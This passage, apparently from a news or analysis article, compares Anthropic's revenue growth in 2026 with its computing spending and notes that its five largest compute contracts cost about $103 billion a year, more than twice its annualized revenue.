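AI revenue has at least grown fast enough to make some of this spending reasonable. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it was a year earlier, while its spending on computation rose about fourfold. A developer on Davidson's path would need revenue to grow only 164% a year. But Anthropic's commitments have grown too. Its five largest computing contracts will cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice its annualized second-quarter revenue.
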